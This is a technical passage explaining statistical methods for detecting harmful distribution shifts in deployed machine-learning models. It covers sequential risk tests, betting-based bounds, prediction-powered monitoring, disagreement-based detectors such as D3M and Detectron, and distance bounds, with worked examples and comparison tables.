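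Low uncertainty does not confirm the assumption either, as the sensor with reversed polarity shows. Suppose its model was always right before the reversal. The transport plan links almost every new reading to an old one with the same sign, so the method estimates that the model is still right and requests no labels, even though the model is now always wrong.

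## Monitors that follow the loss more directly

A handful of labels would reveal the reversed sensor, because the model's loss would be 1 on almost every labelled example. A monitor that uses labels measures the combined effect of new inputs and new label probabilities on the loss, so it doesn't need a loss constant or the assumption of covariate shift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) presents such a monitor as a sequential test, which an operator can check after every new label without raising the overall probability of a false alarm.

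### Comparing two limits on risk

The operator chooses a bounded loss, a tolerated risk increase τ, and a false-alarm probability δ, which is split into δ_P and δ_Q. The test then has three steps.

1. From labelled source data, compute an upper limit U that is at least R(P) with probability 1 − δ_P.
2. After the t-th deployment label, compute a lower limit L_t on R(Q). With probability 1 − δ_Q, none of these limits ever exceeds R(Q), however long monitoring lasts.
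3. Raise an alarm as soon as L_t > U + τ.

If the limits are valid and the risk has risen by at most τ, then at every t

L_t ≤ R(Q) ≤ R(P) + τ ≤ U + τ,

and there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires an invalid limit, which has a probability of at most δ_P + δ_Q = δ.

Ordinary confidence limits do not give this guarantee, because each is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. An operator who runs a separate test every week, each with a 5% false-alarm probability, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the error rate of a standard limit soon exceeded its nominal 10% when they recomputed the limit as data arrived. Dividing the error probability among the checks restores the guarantee but makes the limits looser.

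Inputs affect this test only through the losses. In the running example, a leftward shift lowers the risk but can still set off an MMD alarm, while the sequential test has probability at most δ of ever raising one. A concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged raises the losses, so the test can detect it.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a network for handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10%. Of several alterations to the images, only moving the digit was consistently harmful, although to a person it is arguably the mildest. The result was the same when they retrained the network five times. In another experiment, an image classifier gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and they tested whether the sets now contained the true label less often. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently triggered an alarm.

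Labels are not enough if a monitor tests only whether the data have changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas also simulated conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence that a stream of examples does not come from one fixed distribution. The martingales behaved similarly under a slow benign drift and a slow harmful one, even with a score based on the model's errors. They also failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the start, because the shifted examples all came from the same distribution.

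### Betting that the risk is too high

One way to compute the lower limits is to imagine a gambler who bets that the risk exceeds some level r. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake λ before seeing each loss z. The loss then multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(z − r).

If the risk is at most r, this factor averages at most 1, so no strategy can be expected to make money. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The limit L_t is the lowest r for which the gambler's wealth has not yet reached 1/δ_Q.

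Suppose g in the running example is the probability of an error, so the shift raises the error rate from 55.1% to 66.4%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor bets that the error rate exceeds 60.1%. A stake of 0.265 multiplies the wealth by 1.106 after an error and by 0.841 after a correct prediction. These factors average 1 if the error rate is exactly 60.1%. At the actual rate of 66.4%, the wealth typically reaches 20, the alarm level for δ = 5%, after about 350 labels.

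That calculation assumes the source risk is known and uses the best stake for the new error rate. If the operator has estimated the source risk from 10,000 examples and splits δ equally, Hoeffding's inequality raises the level to 61.4%, the alarm requires a wealth of 40, and the number of labels needed rises to about 690.

When the deployment distribution keeps changing, there is no single R(Q) to estimate. In this case, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running risk, which is the average of the expected losses so far. They use a different formula for the limit because their betting version assumes a constant risk. The running risk rises slowly if the model gets worse after a long period of good performance. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 labelled examples and 30% from then on. With a tolerance of 5 points, the running risk does not exceed 15% until 334 examples after the change,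 even with no sampling error.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead bet that the current risk exceeds a fixed limit. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss, given everything observed so far, has never exceeded the limit. The probability of a false alarm is again at most δ, and the examples need not be independent. They set each stake from the mean and variance of past losses and bet nothing while that mean is below the limit.

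Timans and colleagues' approximate bound on the detection delay grows with log(1/δ) and with the time of the shift, since evidence of a violation must first outweigh the earlier evidence of safety. Larger stakes and larger violations shorten the delay. An operator can also discard old losses to make the test react faster, but they warn that this raises the chance of false alarms.

They compared several monitors on a satellite-image classifier trained on 11 years of data and tested on the next five. Here too the classifier gave sets of possible labels, and the risk was the share of sets without the true label. The risk fell slightly in the second test year and then rose sharply. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the average observed loss exceeded the limit was fast but produced false alarms. Among the monitors with a false-alarm guarantee, the betting test had the shortest delays.

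### A few labels and many predictions

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend the sequential test to operators who can label only a few inputs. Another model, such as a larger network or a language model, guesses the labels of the rest. At each step the operator has n inputs with true labels y and N inputs without them. Writing ỹ for a guessed label, the estimated risk is

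η · (average of ℓ(x,ỹ) over the N unlabelled inputs)

+ average of [ℓ(x,y) − η · ℓ(x,ỹ)] over the n labelled inputs.

The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the guessed labels. Suppose η = 1 and the model's predictions differ from the guessed labels on 15% of the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs, the model's true error rate is 5 points higher than its error rate against the guessed labels. The estimate is then 15% + 5% = 20%.

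The two terms with guessed labels cancel on average, however poor the guesses are, so the estimate is unbiased as long as the operator sets η from earlier data and picks the inputs to label at random. A bank that learns the true label only when a customer reports a fraud does not meet the second condition. With this estimate, the sequential test still has a false-alarm probability of at most δ_P + δ_Q.

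Good guesses reduce the variance of the estimate. For example, suppose that the true and guessed error rates are both 20%, true and guessed errors have a correlation of 0.8, and each step brings 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs. The best η is then 0.75, which reduces the variance by 60%. If the correlation is zero, the best η is also zero and the guesses don't help. However, using the guesses widens the estimate's possible range to between −η and 1 + η, and the confidence limits have to allow for this.

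In experiments with 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, the prediction-powered monitor raised alarms modestly earlier than the monitor that used only the labels. When Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the photographs that an image classifier received, its running risk passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800. For a language model answering questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530 respectively. Better guesses of the labels led to earlier alarms. With the weight η tuned on recent data, the alarm came at step 509 on average when a small model guessed the labels and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did. All these delays are for a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and a lower probability would lengthen them.

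The deployed model's own predictions can stand in for the labels, but not with the 0-or-1 loss, which would then always be zero. Zhang and colleagues instead used a squared loss on the model's predicted probabilities, and the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for labels alone.

They also tested a monitor by Schirmer and others that uses no deployment labels, and it raised no alarm during the image experiment. For error rates, this monitor flags inputs on which the model seems likely to be wrong, for instance because it is uncertain. The deployment error rate is exactly

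share flagged − share flagged but correct + share wrong but not flagged.

The monitor replaces the two unknown shares with the share of source inputs that were flagged although the model was correct. If it flags 30% of deployment inputs, and 8% of source inputs were false flags, its lower bound on the error rate is 22%. The bound is valid only if the share of false flags has not risen by more than the share of deployment inputs on which the monitor misses an error. A shift that makes the model less confident but no less accurate can violate this condition, and detecting the violation requires labelled data.

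### Disagreement among plausible models

An operator can also monitor without labels by looking for other models that fit the source data equally well and checking whether they disagree with the deployed model. Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced in 2023, trains new models to agree with the deployed one on training data and disagree with it on deployment inputs, much as Rosenfeld and Garg train their critics. Each check therefore requires access to the training data and further training.

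*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui et al., 2025) introduces D3M, which avoids both requirements. The network's last layer produces a probability distribution over class scores instead of a single set of scores. For a batch of held-out source inputs, D3M draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from this layer and records the highest rate of disagreement with the model's own predictions. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how much disagreement is normal. In deployment, D3M raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate for a new batch is above the 1 − α quantile of those 1,000 rates.

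The theory covers an ideal version for two-class problems, which searches every model whose source error is no higher than the deployed model's error, ε_f. It assumes that the input determines the label and that this relation does not change. Let ξ be the largest increase in disagreement, from source to deployment, between the deployed model and any model in this plausible set. When the highest disagreement rate in the set rises, the number of deployment inputs needed to detect the shift with probability of about 1 − β is at most of the order of

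(d + log(1/β)) / (ξ − 2ε_f)²,

where d is the VC dimension of the plausible set. With a source error of 5%, reducing ξ from 30 to 20 points halves the difference in the denominator and so quadruples the number of inputs.

Detection can fail when the deployed model's error rate rises but the highest disagreement rate does not. Suppose the error rate goes from 10% to 15%. Another plausible model may disagree with the deployed model on 20% of source inputs, if the two err on different inputs. If no plausible model disagrees with it on more than 15% of deployment inputs, the highest disagreement rate has fallen. The theory then gives a detection probability of the order of α, regardless of sample size.

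If a shift doesn't make any plausible model disagree more with the deployed one, the ideal version's false-alarm probability exceeds α by at most a small term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training examples. But such shifts are a narrower class than those that leave the risk unchanged. Suppose a model validated on adults' X-rays works equally well on children's. Another model just as accurate on adults may fail on children, and disagreement would then rise even though the deployed model's risk had not.

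Nguyen and colleagues show that increased disagreement between two models implies increased error if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation between the input distributions and ε is a limit on source error. This condition can never hold after a real shift. Disagreement is an event, so its probability cannot change by more than the total variation, which is at most κ and therefore less than the required rise.

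The practical version of D3M also departs from the theory. Its sampled predictions were 11 to 15 points less accurate on training data than the model was on validation data, so they did not come from the plausible set. D3M draws each input's label independently from the class probabilities, so the expected disagreement rate is 1 minus the average probability of the model's own predictions. This means D3M largely tracks a version of average confidence.

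### Detection rates and benign drift

Nguyen and colleagues compared the monitors at a false-alarm rate of 10% on three shifts that reduced accuracy. The MMD test used a kernel trained for test power. The table shows how often each method detected the shift from 10 and from 50 deployment inputs.

| Shift | Fall in accuracy | D3M | Detectron | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 11 points | 38%, 69% | 24%, 82% | 9%, 27% |
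| New photographs resembling CIFAR-10 | 13 points | 40%, 74% | 37%, 83% | 24%, 5% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 5 points | 89%, 99% | 97%, 96% | 42%, 69% |

With 50 of the new photographs, the MMD test raised alarms less often than it was allowed to on unshifted data, although accuracy had fallen by 13 points. With 200 inputs, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifts, but its results on small batches varied widely between runs. Its detection rates may also be overstated, because the researchers chose its settings partly to raise those rates and counted only runs with few false alarms on source data. Its main advantage over Detectron is that it needs less computation. On the tissue slides, calibrating D3M took less than a tenth as much.

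In the most relevant test of false alarms, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days, then monitored it in half-year periods to the end of 2021. The patients' characteristics and treatments changed, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the model's performance hardly fell. At α = 5%, D3M kept a low false-positive rate, while the MMD test's rate was elevated. When the researchers instead trained a model on patients aged 18–52 and then mixed in patients over 85, performance fell clearly and all the methods detected the shift.

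### What a distance still adds

| Monitor | Needs in deployment | Main assumptions | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential risk test | Labels | Bounded loss, independent examples | False alarms over the whole period |
| Betting test | Labels | Bounded loss | False alarms over the whole period |
| Prediction-powered monitor | A few random labels, many inputs | Bounded loss, independent examples | False alarms over the whole period |
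| Detectron | Inputs, training data, further training | No concept shift | Missed harmful shifts |
| D3M (ideal version) | Inputs | No concept shift, input determines label | False alarms per batch, and some missed shifts |
| IPM bound | Inputs | Covariate shift, known loss constant | Size of the risk change |

Labelled examples are much more informative than inputs alone. Suppose the distribution has not changed and the operator wants to certify, with 95% confidence, that the risk has risen by at most 0.05. If the observed risks are equal, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 3,000 labelled examples from each distribution. The MMD certificate requires at least 24,600 inputs from each, even for a loss with norm 1.

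Monitoring a distance such as an IPM requires no labels and no change to the model. D3M also needs no labels, but it requires a special last layer. An IPM bound limits how far the risk can have risen, if its assumptions hold, whereas D3M's alarm does not.

One distance also covers every loss in its class. Suppose a company runs 50 models on the same inputs. A single upper limit on the distance, multiplied by each model's loss constant, bounds all 50 risk changes with no correction for the number of models. It also covers any model the company adds later. If the company instead runs a separate betting test for each model, it must allow each test a false-alarm probability of 0.1% to keep the total at 5%. Each test's wealth must then reach 1,000 instead of 20 to raise an alarm, which takes about 2.3 times as many labels.

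The other advantage is earlier detection when labels are late. Suppose the model in the running example receives 1,000 inputs a day and each label arrives after 90 days. Ten days after the shift, the operator has enough inputs to detect that the MMD exceeds the threshold for a tolerance of 0.05. A test based on the usual labels could not begin until day 90. If experts can label inputs on request, as with X-rays, the operator can have them label about 690 randomly chosen recent inputs, enough for the sequential test to show harm of this size. Nobody can supply labels for loan defaults early, so the operator has to act on the distance alone or wait. In both cases, the operator should also collect labels for some randomly chosen inputs while the distance is small, because a concept shift may never change the distance.
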